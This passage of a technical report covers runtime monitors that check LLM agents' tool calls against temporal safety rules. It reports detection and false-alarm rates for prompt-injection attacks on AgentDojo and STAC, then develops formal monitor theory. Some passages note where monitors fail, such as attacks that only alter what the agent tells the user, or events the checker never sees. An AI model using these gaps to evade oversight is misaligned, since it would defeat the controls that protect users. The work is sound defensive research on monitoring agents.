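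### Why the records contain no approvals

The missing approvals never happened in AgentDojo, so a better log would not have recovered them. Each run has exactly one user message, which sets the task before the agent proposes any action. The user has no later turn in which to approve an action, and none of the 68 tools prompts the user for approval.

STAC allows up to five user messages, but its attacks work by taking the harmful step without going back to the user. A search for approvals by tool name matched only 6 of the 483 chains. When Kekatos and colleagues instead searched the user's messages for clear permission, they found it in 39 chains, but it came before the harmful step in only 3.

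For comparison, they examined 1,980 runs from τ-bench, a customer-service benchmark whose policy requires the agent to get the user's confirmation before changing anything.

| | AgentDojo | STAC | τ-bench |
|---|---|---|---|
| User messages per run, on average | 1.00 | 2.61 | 7.08 |
| Runs with permission before the action | 0 of 6,899 | 3 of 483 | 1,039 of 1,980 |

So approvals do appear in records when users have a chance to give them. But none of τ-bench's 26 tools is an approval tool, and all 1,039 permissions are in ordinary user messages, so a log of tool calls would miss them all. A checker for these runs needs the user's messages and a reliable way to recognise consent in them. τ-bench doesn't label attacks, so Kekatos and colleagues could not measure whether the approvals would have made the five rules more accurate.

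### Adding one field at a time

The AgentDojo records do contain some payee names and account numbers, so Kekatos and colleagues could test how much extra detail helps. They started with the two banking rules described earlier (the first two rows below), then added fields one at a time.

| What the record contains | Successful attacks caught | Benign runs flagged |
|---|---|---|
| type of action | 79.2% | 11 of 25 |
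| + identity of the payee | 70.0% | 6 of 25 |
| + trusted source of the payee's details | 70.0% | 6 of 25 |
| + approvals | no data in 1,545 runs | no data |
| + times and system states | no data in 1,545 runs | no data |

Adding the payee's identity made the rule more selective, raising it from 1.8 to 2.9 times as likely to fire on a successful attack as on a benign run. The added field reduced false alarms for 20 of 22 models and did not change them for the other two. A similar rule for the office tasks, which flagged only emails to people outside the user's contacts, reduced false alarms from 7 to 5 out of 46 but also lowered detection from 42.5% to 39.2%.

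Adding the source of the payee's details changed neither figure, but it matters when there is an attacker. A record that outsiders can write to is not a reliable history. Tying values to the agent's own lookups removed the weakness the researchers tested.

*Symbolic Temporal Supervision of LLM Agents Using Contracts* also found that it helps to record where a value came from. Its monitor blocked actions aimed at a person, account or address that had first appeared in a tool result, unless the user had named the target or the task called for it. In a replay of AgentDojo runs by 22 models, this reduced the share of successful attacks from 18.0% to 5.3%, with a false alarm rate of 0.8%. But the monitor took its list of legitimate targets partly from the benchmark's own reference solutions, which a deployed checker wouldn't have. Of the attacks it missed, 82% involved no malicious tool call.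 Some of them only changed what the agent told the user, which a monitor that checks only tool calls can't block.

None of the benchmarks that Kekatos and colleagues examined for attacks records the time of each event, so they wrote short logs with timestamps to show what times would add. One rule allows the agent to export data only if the user gave consent less than 24 hours earlier. The monitor MonPoly allowed an export 12 hours after consent and flagged the same export after 48 hours. These tests show that MonPoly can apply such a rule, but they don't measure how often real agents would break it.

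### How far these results carry

All the detection rates come from replaying finished runs. A live check would block the first forbidden action, and we can't tell from a replay whether the agent would then give up, ask the user or try another way. A false alarm on a benign run likewise means that a live check would have blocked an action, but the task might still have succeeded.

The 29.3% false alarm rate comes from 123 benign runs, so its 95% confidence interval is 22.0% to 37.8%. The main results also come from a model that was more than two years old when the study appeared. Across the 22 models whose undefended runs AgentDojo publishes, detection rates ranged from 48.4% to 91.7% and false alarm rates from 16.7% to 34.8%. Newer agents may use tools differently or resist these attacks better.

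The conversion to events also affects the results. The researchers assigned tools to risk types by keywords in their names, and the keywords gave the right type for 47 of the 54 tools they had labelled by hand. With other reasonable assignments, detection on AgentDojo ranged from 69.0% to 79.9% and false alarms from 26.0% to 43.9%. Broader definitions of "risky" usually caught more attacks but also raised more false alarms.

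### A twelve-field record

Kekatos and colleagues propose that benchmarks record twelve fields for each event.

| Fields | What they let a check take into account |
|---|---|
| timestamp, session_id | when the event happened and in which session |
| actor, tool, action | who did what, and with which tool |
| object, recipient | what the action affected and who received it |
| source, trust_domain | where a value came from and whether to trust that source |
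| approval_id | which approval covers the action |
| state_before, state_after | what the action changed |

The benchmarks the researchers studied record tools, actions, and some objects and recipients. They lack times, approval and session identifiers, system states and trust domains. The researchers expect the missing fields to be easy to add, because the software that runs the agent already has the information when it calls a tool.

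Few rules need all twelve fields. The check in the running example needs the order of events, the files and recipients involved, and a link from each approval to what it covers. Including a field doesn't guarantee that it will be filled. If a benchmark never gives the user a turn after the agent's proposal, approval_id will be empty in every run.

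## Building the checker and stating the invariant

Once the log contains every event a rule depends on, the simplest checker keeps the entire log and tests a condition on it. This works for every safety property, but most rules need far less memory.

### Keeping the whole log

In *Proving Prefix Safety Properties*, Will Schultz (2020) asked the TLA+ mailing list how to prove the property "*x* = 1 at most once". TLA+ is Leslie Lamport's language for describing systems. The property is a safety property because no later step can undo a second occurrence of *x* = 1. But it can't be checked from a single state, since a state with *x* = 1 could be the first occurrence or the second.

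Schultz's example program starts with *x* = 0 and adds 1 at each step until *x* = 2. He gave it an extra variable, xHist, which starts as an empty list. Each step appends the new value of *x* to the list. The property then becomes a condition on a single state:

> xHist does not contain the value 1 at two different positions.

The program has three reachable states, with the lists ⟨⟩, ⟨1⟩ and ⟨1, 2⟩, and the condition holds in all of them. The list leaves out the initial value of *x*, which doesn't matter here because that value is 0. If the program could start with *x* = 1, the list would miss that first occurrence of 1, and the condition would allow one occurrence too many.

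The same method works for any safety property. We add a variable *H* that holds the history so far, and state the invariant "*H* is not a bad prefix". If every reachable state satisfies the invariant, no run has a bad prefix, so every run meets the property. If some reachable state violates it, the system can produce a history that cannot be extended to a run that meets the property. Stephan Merz (2020), replying to Schultz, called this the standard way to express and prove such properties. The method works even for the drinks machine from the start of the report, because *H* contains every coin and every drink.

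The drawback is that *H* grows at every step. A program that alternates forever between two states has infinitely many states once it keeps a log, so a search that visits each reachable state never finishes.

### Replacing the log with one Boolean

Merz replaced the list with a single true-or-false variable, hasBeenOne. It becomes true when *x* equals 1 and stays true from then on. The rule is that if hasBeenOne is true, the next value of *x* must not be 1.

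| *x* | xHist | hasBeenOne | *x* ≥ 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | ⟨⟩ | false | false |
| 1 | ⟨1⟩ | true | true |
| 2 | ⟨1, 2⟩ | true | true |

Merz's rule concerns a state and the step that follows it, which is what a per-step check tests. A condition on a single state needs more than one Boolean, because *x* = 1 with hasBeenOne true could describe the first occurrence or the second. Adding a third value, "violated", removes the ambiguity. The monitor for the running example has a "violated" state for the same reason.

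The last column of the table shows that *x* ≥ 1 agrees with hasBeenOne in every reachable state, so, as Merz noted, this program doesn't need the extra variable. A program that took *x* from 0 to 1 and back to 0 would need it, because *x* ≥ 1 would then be false while hasBeenOne was still true.

### What makes a history variable harmless

A proof about a program with an added variable is useful only if the original program behaves in the same way. Owicki and Gries (1976), in *An Axiomatic Proof Technique for Parallel Programs I*, gave a test of the program's text. The added variables may appear only in assignments to added variables, so the program can't use them in a condition or to calculate the value of an ordinary variable. If a program passes this test, any result about its inputs and outputs that doesn't mention the added variables remains true after they are deleted.

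In the running example, an instruction that raises the flag after a read passes the test. An instruction that skips a send when the flag is up fails it, because the flag affects what the program does. A per-step check fails the test by design. A developer can use the flag only as a record, to prove that an agent already follows the rule, or can connect it to a gate that enforces the rule. In the second case, the proof applies only while the gate is in place.

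Suppose each event *e* changes the recorded value from *h* to *f*(*h*, *e*), where *f* is defined for every *h* and *e*, and the system's next step never depends on *h*. Then every run of the original system corresponds to exactly one run of the system with *h* added, and deleting *h* gives back the original run. If *f* were undefined for some *h* and *e*, the enlarged system couldn't take that step, so adding *h* would change what the system does.

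The record also has to change in the same step as the event. If a program reads a confidential file and raises the flag one step later, a parallel process could send a message in between, while the flag is still down. Owicki and Gries's programming language includes a statement that executes several instructions as one indivisible action, which a program can use to read the file and raise the flag together.

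### Where history variables came from

Owicki and Gries said that many people had independently recognised the need for such variables, and that the earliest reference they had found was Clint's *Program proving* (1973). Clint gave rules for proving the correctness of programs with coroutines, which are routines that hand control back and forth, each resuming where it stopped. The paper's example is a program that compiles histograms. Lynch and Vaandrager's *Forward and Backward Simulations* (1995) traces the basic idea further back, to work by Lucas.

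Owicki and Gries needed the variables for parallel programs, where the result can depend on the order in which processes act. The variables recorded past events and marked which part of a program was running.

*The Existence of Refinement Mappings* (Abadi and Lamport, 1988; journal version 1991) used history variables to compare two descriptions of the same system. Suppose a specification describes a display that shows the lowest bit of a three-bit clock, and an implementation alternates between 0 and 1. Both produce the same display, but the displayed bit doesn't determine the state of the clock, so no function can map the implementation's states to the specification's. Adding a history variable that counts the implementation's steps supplies the missing information. The paper also introduced prophecy variables, which record choices that the system has yet to make.

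In 1980, Edmund Clarke argued that recording a whole computation can complicate a proof, and that people should avoid doing so if possible. He changed Clint's rules so that proofs about simple coroutines no longer needed history variables, and applied the new rules to Clint's own histogram program. But he accepted that some extensions of coroutines appear to need history variables. Clint replied in *On the use of history variables* (1981) that the variables make some proofs clearer, that avoiding them sometimes forces people to write badly structured programs, and that some proofs need them.

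Lamport partly sided with Clarke in his later commentary on *Proving the Correctness of Multiprocess Programs* (1977). He thought a proof based on a history variable misses the real reason a program works, because the program's next step depends on its current state and not on its history. He made an exception for requirements that are themselves about history, which may need such variables.

Schultz had the same worry and later sketched a proof without the log. The proof would start the example program at *x* = 1 and show that *x* never equals 1 again. But "*x* is not 1" is false in the starting state, so it isn't strictly an invariant. Schultz suggested adding a Boolean to mark the starting state, which brings back a little memory. Lamport replied in the same discussion (2020) that most formal methods have to rely on history variables for complicated safety properties. TLA+ also lets people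 write the property as a second system and prove that the original system implements it.

Rules for agents usually fall under Lamport's exception. For example, "No send after an unapproved read" depends on past actions, and an agent's own state may not reliably record reads and approvals. Clarke's advice still applies to the size of the record, since this rule needs only a flag, not a full transcript.

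### A monitor for the running example

The monitor for the running example is the three-state automaton from earlier, with "clean" standing for "flag down" and "tainted" for "flag up". It starts in "clean", and the table gives its next state after each event.

| Current state | *r* (read) | *a* (approval) | *s* (send) | *o* (other) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| clean | tainted | clean | clean | clean |
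| tainted | tainted | clean | violated | tainted |
| violated | violated | violated | violated | violated |

For the history *r a r s*, the monitor moves from "clean" to "tainted", back to "clean", to "tainted" again and finally to "violated".

In general, a monitor has a set of states *Q*, a starting state *q*₀ and an update function δ. The function gives a next state δ(*q*, *e*) for every monitor state *q* and every event *e*. Write δ\*(*h*) for the state that the monitor reaches from *q*₀ after the history *h*. The monitor is correct for a property *P* if

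> δ\*(*h*) = violated if and only if *h* is a bad prefix of *P*.

### The product and its theorem

The product runs the system and the monitor side by side. Write *s* –*e*→ *s′* when the event *e* can take the system from state *s* to state *s′*. The states of the product are pairs (*s*, *q*) of a system state and a monitor state. It starts in a pair (*s*₀, *q*₀), where *s*₀ is a starting state of the system, and has the following steps:

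> (*s*, *q*) –*e*→ (*s′*, δ(*q*, *e*)) whenever *s* –*e*→ *s′*.

The monitor never blocks a step, because δ always has a value. The second half of the pair is therefore a history variable, and adding it doesn't change what the system can do.

> **Theorem.** If *P* is a safety property and the monitor is correct for *P*, then the system meets *P* if and only if no reachable pair contains "violated".

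The proof first shows that the product keeps an accurate record. A history *h* can lead the product to (*s*, *q*) if and only if *h* can lead the system to *s* and *q* = δ\*(*h*). This follows by induction on the length of *h*:

- **Empty history.** The product is in some pair (*s*₀, *q*₀), and δ\* of the empty history is *q*₀.
- **One more event.** Suppose the claim holds for *h*. To follow *h* with *e*, the product has to take a step from some (*s*, *q*) that *h* can reach, where *q* = δ\*(*h*). By definition, it can move to (*s′*, *q′*) exactly when *s* –*e*→ *s′* and *q′* = δ(δ\*(*h*), *e*). The latter is δ\* of the longer history, so the claim holds for that history too.

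Suppose some reachable pair contains "violated". The system can produce a history *h* that leads to this pair, and *h* is a bad prefix because the monitor is correct. The system must continue after *h*, if only by doing nothing forever, and every continuation breaks *P*, so the system has a run that breaks *P*.

Conversely, suppose the system has a run that breaks *P*. Because *P* is a safety property, the run has a bad prefix *h*. The monitor is in "violated" after *h*, so the pair the product reaches after *h* contains "violated".

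Only the second half relies on *P* being a safety property. That half fails for the refund rule because a run can break the rule without having a bad prefix.

The proof doesn't require *Q* to be finite. A monitor can keep the whole log as its state, append each event to it, and treat every bad prefix as "violated". A monitor for the drinks machine can keep a number as its state. But a search is certain to finish only if there are finitely many pairs to visit. A system with |*S*| states and a monitor with |*Q*| states give at most |*S*| × |*Q*| pairs.

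*Model Checking of Safety Properties* (Kupferman and Vardi, 2010) explains how the theorem simplifies the search for violations. Standard methods for general sequence properties look for a bad cycle, a loop that the system could repeat forever while breaking the requirement. For a safety property, the search only has to find a reachable bad state. If it finds one, it can return a finite history that shows what went wrong.

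### One product in full

A small example program has four states. From *p0*, it either reads a confidential file and moves to *p1* or does something else and moves to *p2*. From *p1*, it moves to *p2* on either an approval or some other event. From *p2*, it sends a message and moves to *p3*, where it stops.

Four program states and three monitor states give twelve pairs. Starting from (*p0*, clean) and following every step, a search reaches six of them.

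| Reachable pair | Histories that lead there | Next pairs |
|---|---|---|
| (*p0*, clean) | none yet | *r* to (*p1*, tainted), *o* to (*p2*, clean) |
| (*p1*, tainted) | *r* | *a* to (*p2*, clean), *o* to (*p2*, tainted) |
| (*p2*, clean) | *o*; *r a* | *s* to (*p3*, clean) |
| (*p2*, tainted) | *r o* | *s* to (*p3*, violated) |
| (*p3*, clean) | *o s*; *r a s* | stops |
| (*p3*, violated) | *r o s* | stops |

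The pair (*p3*, violated) is reachable, so the program breaks the rule. The search also finds the history that leads to this pair, *r o s*, in which the program reads a file, does something unrelated and then sends a message without approval.

The program state *p2* appears with both "clean" and "tainted". A checker that is given the program's complete current state and the proposed action, but not the program's history, has to give the same verdict on the send in both cases. It therefore fails, even though it has more information than the memoryless check from the start of the report, which had only the proposed action.

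A developer could fix the program by removing the step from *p1* to *p2* on *o*, so that only an approval leads out of *p1*. The reachable pairs are then (*p0*, clean), (*p1*, tainted), (*p2*, clean) and (*p3*, clean). None contains "violated", so the program follows the rule. The monitor is in "clean" whenever the program reaches *p2*, so the program's own state contains the information needed to check the rule, just as *x* ≥ 1 did in the TLA+ example.

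The developer could instead leave the program unchanged and have a gate block the send at (*p2*, tainted). This also makes "violated" unreachable, so the invariant would hold. But the program has no other step from *p2*, so after *r o* it would be stuck there and never finish its task.

### Correspondence invariants

Listing the reachable pairs works for small systems. For large or infinite ones, Alpern and Schneider describe a proof method that replaces the list with a condition *C*_q on system states for each monitor state *q*. They call these conditions correspondence invariants. Whenever the monitor is in state *q*, the system's state must satisfy *C*_q.

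Their automata read system states and reject a run when they have no transition for the next one. For monitors that read events and have a "violated" state, the method comes down to three checks:

1. Every starting state of the system satisfies the condition for *q*₀.
2. If *s* satisfies *C*_q and *s* –*e*→ *s′*, then *s′* satisfies the condition for δ(*q*, *e*).
3. No system state satisfies the condition for "violated".

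The first two checks show, by induction, that *s* satisfies *C*_q in every reachable pair (*s*, *q*). The third check then rules out every pair that contains "violated". Each check involves at most one step of the system, so nobody has to reason about whole runs.

In the four-state program, each condition can be a set of program states. The table lists the smallest sets that pass the first two checks.

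| Monitor state | Original program | Program without the step from *p1* on *o* |
|---|---|---|
| clean | *p0*, *p2*, *p3* | *p0*, *p2*, *p3* |
| tainted | *p1*, *p2* | *p1* |
| violated | *p3* | none |

The original program fails the third check. Its step from *p1* on *o* forces *p2* into the set for "tainted", and the send from *p2* then forces *p3* into the set for "violated". The corrected program passes all three checks.

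The method is more useful when a search would never finish. Suppose we remove the upper limit from the TLA+ example, so that *x* starts at 0 and increases by 1 forever. A monitor for "*x* = 1 at most once" reads each new value and has the states "not yet", "once" and "violated". Let the conditions be *x* = 0 for "not yet", *x* ≥ 1 for "once", and a condition that is always false for "violated". From *x* = 0, the next value is 1, so the monitor moves to "once" and *x* ≥ 1 holds. From any *x* ≥ 1, the next value is at least 2, so the monitor stays in "once" and *x* ≥ 1 still holds. This proves that the monitor never reaches "violated", even though the program has infinitely many states.

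The conditions have to be strong enough to support the next step. If the condition for "once" were *x* ≥ 0, it would be true whenever the monitor was in "once", but it would also allow *x* = 0. From there, the next value is 1 and the monitor moves to "violated", so the second and third checks can't both succeed. Such a failure shows that the conditions don't prove the property, but the program may still satisfy it.

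### The subset construction

Developers may find it easier to describe a forbidden pattern than to write a transition table. In the running example, the pattern is a read followed by a send, with no approval in between. A nondeterministic automaton can express this pattern directly. Unlike a monitor, it may have several possible next states, or none, for the same event. It recognises a bad prefix if at least one sequence of choices ends in an accepting state.

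The automaton for this pattern has three states:

- In "waiting", it stays where it is on every event, but on a read it can also move to "watching".
- In "watching", it stays on reads and other events, has no transition for an approval, and moves to "caught" on a send.
- In "caught", which is the accepting state, it stays forever.

A checker can't determine in advance which of a nondeterministic automaton's choices will turn out to be right, so the subset construction tracks every state the automaton could be in. After each event, the checker replaces the current set with all the states the automaton could reach on that event from any state in the set.

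| Current set | *r* | *a* | *s* | *o* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| {waiting} | {waiting, watching} | {waiting} | {waiting} | {waiting} |
| {waiting, watching} | {waiting, watching} | {waiting} | {waiting, caught} | {waiting, watching} |

Once a set contains "caught", every later set does too, so the checker can treat all such sets as the single state "violated". This gives the earlier monitor, with {waiting} as "clean" and {waiting, watching} as "tainted".

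If the automaton instead describes the allowed runs, a history is a bad prefix when no state in the current set can still lead to acceptance. Kupferman and Vardi use this test for Büchi automata that describe safety properties.

An automaton with *n* states has 2ⁿ subsets of states. In the example, only four of the eight can occur, but Kupferman and Vardi proved that exponential growth is sometimes unavoidable. One of their examples translates roughly into the rule that the first file an agent sends after a handover must not be one it read before the handover. If the agent works with *n* files, a nondeterministic automaton for violations needs only about *n* states, because it can guess which file will break the rule. A monitor has to record which files the agent has read, and there are 2ⁿ possible sets, which is more than a million for 20 files.

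If the developer writes the rule in linear temporal logic, a notation with operators such as "always" and "until", the growth can be doubly exponential, because translating the formula into an automaton can cause one exponential increase and the subset construction another. These are worst cases. A later section calculates the smallest monitor for a given rule.

The subset construction doesn't work for every requirement on infinite runs. Alpern and Schneider give the example of requiring that a condition *p* eventually become true and stay true. A nondeterministic automaton can guess when *p* becomes permanently true. A checker that tracks sets of states can't distinguish a run where one guess survives from a run where new guesses keep replacing failed ones, as happens when *p* keeps alternating between true and false. This problem doesn't arise for safety properties, because their violations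 show up in finite histories.

### When some events are hidden

A similar construction handles events that the checker never receives. Lynch and Vaandrager model hidden steps as internal actions, which they delete from the visible record of a run. They relate each visible record to all the states the system could be in after it.

A checker can update this set of possible states after each observed event. It begins with the initial states and every state that hidden events could lead to from them. When it observes an event, it drops the states in which that event was impossible, applies the event to the rest, and again adds every state that hidden events could lead to.

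If the checker in the running example doesn't receive reads and has only the monitor's transition table, its set of possible states stays at {clean, tainted}, because a hidden read could come at any time, even right after an approval. It therefore has to refuse every send, as we saw in the previous section.

If the checker also knows the original four-state program, it can track pairs of program and monitor states.

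| Observed so far | Possible monitor states without the program | Possible pairs with the program |
|---|---|---|
| nothing | clean, tainted | (*p0*, clean), (*p1*, tainted) |
| *o* | clean, tainted | (*p2*, clean), (*p2*, tainted) |
| *a* | clean, tainted | (*p2*, clean) |

After *a*, the checker can now allow the send, because the program accepts an approval only in *p1* and can't read another file from *p2*. After *o*, the checker still has to refuse the send, because the program may have read the file.

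The extra permission is only as reliable as the description of the program. A language model with a general file-reading tool can usually read another file at any time, so a realistic description of such an agent rules out very little.

The checker should refuse an action that would take at least one of the possible states to "violated". It can report a definite violation only if all of the possible states are "violated", because hidden events make the history itself uncertain. With the nondeterministic automaton, one possible state at "caught" was enough to prove a violation, because the history was fully observed and the automaton's choices were only different ways of reading it.

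### Checking all runs or one run

A developer can use the same monitor to prove a system correct in advance or to check a single run. The proof examines every reachable pair and so covers every run, but it needs a description of everything the system can do. Checking a single run follows only one path through the product, so it needs just the monitor and the events as they arrive. If that path never reaches "violated", the run has been acceptable so far, but another run of the same system might not be. In the four-state program, a test that happened to produce *r a s* would pass, although *r o s* breaks the rule.

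A monitor can also be good enough for a proof in advance but detect violations too late for a live check. Kupferman and Vardi call an automaton tight if it recognises every bad prefix, and fine if it recognises at least one bad prefix of every run that breaks the rule. Suppose a monitor enters "violated" one event after an unapproved send. A search of the product still finds every faulty system, because every violating run eventually reaches "violated", but a live check that relies on this monitor lets the message go out.

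Kupferman and Vardi show that for the safety formulas people are likely to write, a fine automaton is no harder to build than the standard automaton for the formula, so it avoids the doubly exponential growth in size. But it can detect a violation late when the formula contains a hidden contradiction. For example, "always, either *p* holds now, or *q* both holds and doesn't hold at the next step" means that *p* always holds. A violation is complete as soon as *p* is false, but an automaton that follows the wording doesn't detect it until the next step.

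A developer can prove properties of an agent and its gate in advance, even though nobody has a complete description of what the language model will do next. The developer describes the agent as a system with a single state *m*, in which *r*, *a*, *s* and *o* are always possible. This description includes every sequence of events that any agent could produce. Without a gate, the product of this system and the monitor reaches (*m*, clean), (*m*, tainted) and (*m*, violated). If the gate blocks *s* whenever the monitor is in "tainted", the product reaches only the first two. The gated agent therefore follows the rule whatever language model it uses, provided that every read, approval and send reaches the checker in the right order.

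## Calculating how much the checker must remember

A monitor that keeps the whole log always has enough information, and the subset construction often produces a smaller monitor, but neither method gives the minimum memory needed. That minimum depends only on the requirement. A developer can calculate it before building a monitor by grouping histories that allow exactly the same continuations and counting the groups.

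### Residuals

The residual of a history *h* is the set of continuations that *h* still permits. For a safety property, finite continuations are enough to work with, because an infinite continuation breaks the property only if one of its finite beginnings already does. So:

> Res(*h*) is the set of all finite sequences *w* such that *hw* is not a bad prefix.

In the running example, the histories *o*, *r a* and *r r a o* have the same residual. After each, the agent may continue with any sequence that would have been acceptable at the start of a run. The history *r* has a smaller residual, which contains *a s* but not *s*. The residual of *r s* is empty, because no continuation can undo the violation. Every history has one of these three residuals, which correspond to the monitor states "clean", "tainted" and "violated".

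### The Myhill–Nerode theorem

This correspondence holds for every safety property. It is a form of a theorem named after the mathematicians John Myhill and Anil Nerode.

> **Theorem.** Two histories may share a monitor state exactly when they have the same residual. The smallest correct monitor has one state for each residual.

The proof has two halves:

- **Different residuals need different states.** Suppose *h* and *h′* lead a correct monitor to the same state. From there, any continuation *w* leads it to the same state in both cases, so it enters "violated" after *hw* if and only if it does so after *h′w*. Since the monitor is correct, *hw* is a bad prefix if and only if *h′w* is. The two residuals are therefore equal.
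- **One state per residual is enough.** Let the residuals themselves be the states, starting with the residual of the empty history. After an event *e*, the new residual contains *w* exactly when the old one contained *ew*, so the monitor can work out its next state from the current state and the event. The empty residual serves as "violated", because a history is a bad prefix exactly when it permits no continuation.

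A finite automaton can therefore check a safety property if and only if the property has finitely many residuals. This makes precise the earlier condition that only finitely many distinctions about the past matter.

The first half of the proof also covers approvers that aren't automata. If a step-by-step approver is in the same state after two histories with different residuals, it will give a wrong verdict on some continuation of at least one of them.

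A monitor's live states are all its states except "violated". A check that refuses every forbidden action never enters "violated", so it only has to store the current live state.

### Finding a lower bound

Listing every residual can be hard, but a developer can often find the minimum in three steps:

1. Guess which facts about the past matter, and write down one permitted history for each combination of them.
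2. For every two histories on the list, find a continuation that the rule permits after one and forbids after the other.
3. Count the histories. No correct monitor has fewer live states than this.

If nobody can find a separating continuation for two histories, the fact that distinguishes them may not matter. To show that the count is exact, the developer describes a monitor with that many live states. Roşu's *On Safety Properties and Their Monitoring* uses the same kind of argument to show how much space a monitor needs. Any monitor needs about log₂ *N* bits to tell *N* situations apart.

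For the running example, the list contains the empty history and *r*. The continuation *s* separates them, so every correct monitor has at least two live states. The monitor in the previous section has exactly two, so one bit is necessary and sufficient.

### One approval per file

Suppose each of *n* confidential files needs its own approval. The agent may send only if every file it has read has been approved since the agent last read it.

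The checker must remember which files are waiting for approval. For each set *A* of files, take the history in which the agent reads the files in *A* and does nothing else. If *A* and *B* are different sets, one of them contains a file that the other lacks. Suppose that file is in *A*. The continuation "approve every file in *B*, then send" is acceptable after the history for *B*, but after the history for *A* it leaves that file unapproved, so the send breaks the rule. All 2ⁿ histories therefore have different residuals.

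For n files, a monitor that stores the set of waiting files has exactly 2ⁿ live states. For 20 files, that is 1,048,576 states, but the monitor can store its current state as 20 flags, one per file.

Storing only the number of waiting files would not work. The number is 1 after reading either file 1 or file 2, but "approve file 1, then send" is acceptable only after reading file 1.

### Ten steps after a read

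Two rules with almost the same wording can need very different amounts of memory. For the first, "no send within 10 steps after a read", a monitor can count down the steps for which sends remain forbidden. A read sets the count to 10, and every other event lowers it by 1 until it reaches 0. The count has 11 possible values, so the monitor has 11 live states.

The checker can't have fewer than eleven states, because it must distinguish any two counts *i* and *j*, with *i* smaller than *j*. After *i* other events, the first count has reached 0, so the rule permits a send, but the second is still above 0, so the rule forbids it. Eleven states fit in four bits.

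The second rule is "no send exactly 10 steps after a read". The monitor must record which of the last 10 events were reads, because each of those reads forbids a send at a different moment. There are 2¹⁰ = 1,024 patterns of reads and other events. If two patterns differ in the event *j* places back, follow each with 10 − *j* events that are neither reads nor sends, then a send. That send comes exactly 10 steps after the differing event, so it breaks the rule in one case and not in the other. The monitor therefore needs 1,024 live states, or 10 bits.

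Under the first rule, a new read makes all earlier reads irrelevant because its ban ends last, but under the second rule, no read makes another irrelevant. A nondeterministic automaton for violations of the second rule has only 12 states: one for waiting, ten for counting down from a guessed read, and one for a violation. The subset construction turns these into the 1,024 live states.

### Thirty rules side by side

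Suppose a developer imposes 30 rules like the running example, each with its own kind of read, approval and send. Each rule alone has two live states. Any combination of raised flags can occur, so together the rules have 2³⁰, or about 1.07 billion, live states. The checker must distinguish all of them, because any two differ in at least one flag, and the matching kind of send is allowed in one and forbidden in the other.

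A transition table for the combined monitor would have a row for each live state and a column for each of the 90 kinds of event, or about 97 billion entries. The developer can instead use thirty separate monitors, each with two live states and three relevant events, which need 180 entries in total and 30 bits of memory. Schneider recommends splitting large policies in this way, partly because people find a single large policy hard to understand. The combined policy rejects a run exactly when at least one of the simple policies does.

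The number of joint live states is this high only because the rules are independent. If a second rule forbade uploads after an unapproved read, and the same reads and approvals counted for both rules, the two flags would always agree. The pair would then have two such states instead of four, and one bit could store both flags.

### Three meanings of "small"

These examples show that a monitor can be small in one sense and large in another.

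| Requirement | Live states | Bits | What a person could read |
|---|---|---|---|
| running example | 2 | 1 | whether a read is waiting for approval |
| 20 files, one approval each | 1,048,576 | 20 | a list of the files waiting for approval |
| no send within 10 steps after a read | 11 | 4 | the number of steps until sending is allowed |
| no send exactly 10 steps after a read | 1,024 | 10 | which of the next 10 steps must not be a send |
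| 30 independent rules | 1,073,741,824 | 30 | a list of the rules that now forbid something |

The number of states matters for a proof done in advance, which must visit every reachable pair in the product. A live check follows a single run, so it needs only enough bits to store its current state, and all five requirements fit in four bytes. The last column matters if a person has to make or review a decision. They would probably find a list of three waiting files easier to use than a pattern of forbidden steps, even though the monitor that produces the list has a thousand times as many states.

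Schneider describes larger automata with variables instead of drawing every state. His automaton for access control stores the current users, the objects and each user's rights to each object. Seven short commands describe which operations it permits and how they change the stored sets. A diagram would be unusable because it would need a separate state for every possible combination of rights.

### Rules that no finite memory can check

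Some safety properties have infinitely many residuals. Schneider's example requires a variable *x* to equal, at each step, the sum of all its earlier values. Taken literally, this permits only zeros, because the sum before the first step is 0. If the first value is free and *x* can be any whole number, the property has infinitely many residuals.

If the first value is 5, the next must be 5, and if it is 6, the next must be 6, so each possible first value has its own residual, and there are infinitely many. There are still infinitely many if the first value is fixed at 1, because the run must then continue 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on, and each new required value gives a new residual. No finite automaton can therefore check the rule, but a monitor can check it by storing the sum. If *x* were a 64-bit number, the rule would have finitely many residuals and 64 bits would hold the sum, but there would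 be far too many states to list.

The drinks machine also has infinitely many residuals, one for each possible surplus of coins over drinks. The memory needed also has no fixed limit when a rule covers an unlimited supply of files, although *Efficient runtime verification of first-order temporal properties* notes that a fixed amount is enough for temporal rules that don't refer to data.

Schneider didn't consider this a practical limitation. Mechanisms with modest storage already enforced the security policies that mattered in real systems, and he saw no reason to expect special-purpose policies to be different. This was an expectation about policies in 2000, and he did not test it with measurements.

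Roşu shows that checking a safety property can be arbitrarily hard, so memory isn't the only obstacle. Suppose a rule allows a send as event number *n* only if the *n*th program on some fixed list of all programs eventually stops. This is a safety property, because a forbidden send can't be undone, and a checker only has to remember *n*. But no program can always work out the verdict, since that would solve the halting problem. So even when a complete history guarantees that the right invariant exists, the invariant may be impossible to compute.

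### Formulas about the future

A rule that is short to write can need an enormous monitor. Kupferman and Vardi showed that, for a safety formula of length *n* in linear temporal logic, an automaton that recognises all bad prefixes needs at most 2^(2^O(*n*)) states, and some formulas require at least 2^(2^Ω(√*n*)). Here O(*n*) means at most a constant times *n*, and Ω(√*n*) means at least a constant times √*n*.

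Their example for the lower bound amounts to a rule that an agent issuing *m*-bit codes must follow each handover immediately with a code it has not issued before. As in the earlier rule about files and a handover, the monitor has to record a set, here the set of codes already issued. There are 2^*m* codes, so there are 2^(2^*m*) possible sets. The monitor must distinguish any two of them, because a handover followed by a code that is in only one set breaks the rule for that set but not for the other.

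For codes of five bits, the monitor needs 32 bits of memory and has more than four billion live states. For codes of ten bits, it needs 1,024 bits, and its number of states has 309 digits. Yet the length of the formula grows only with *m*², because it compares codes bit by bit instead of listing them. The square root in the lower bound comes from this *m*².

Kupferman and Vardi's smaller alternative is the fine automaton from the previous section, which need not recognise every bad prefix. They build it to recognise histories that contain the whole explanation of a violation, which they call informative prefixes. The test of a history starts with the negation of the rule as an obligation at the first event. Each event either settles an obligation or leaves something for the next event to settle. The history is informative if no obligations remain at the end.

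For "always *p*", the obligation is "at some point, not *p*". It carries over from each event to the next until an event where *p* is false settles it. This also explains why detection is late for the earlier formula with a hidden contradiction, where the event at which *p* is false leaves an obligation about *q* at the next step.

The number of states in the automaton for informative prefixes is at most exponential in the length of the formula, rather than doubly exponential. The automaton detects every violating run if the formula's only temporal operators are "next" and "release" and negations apply only to basic conditions. Many rules for agents fit this form, because "release" can express both "always" and the version of "until" that doesn't require the awaited event to happen.

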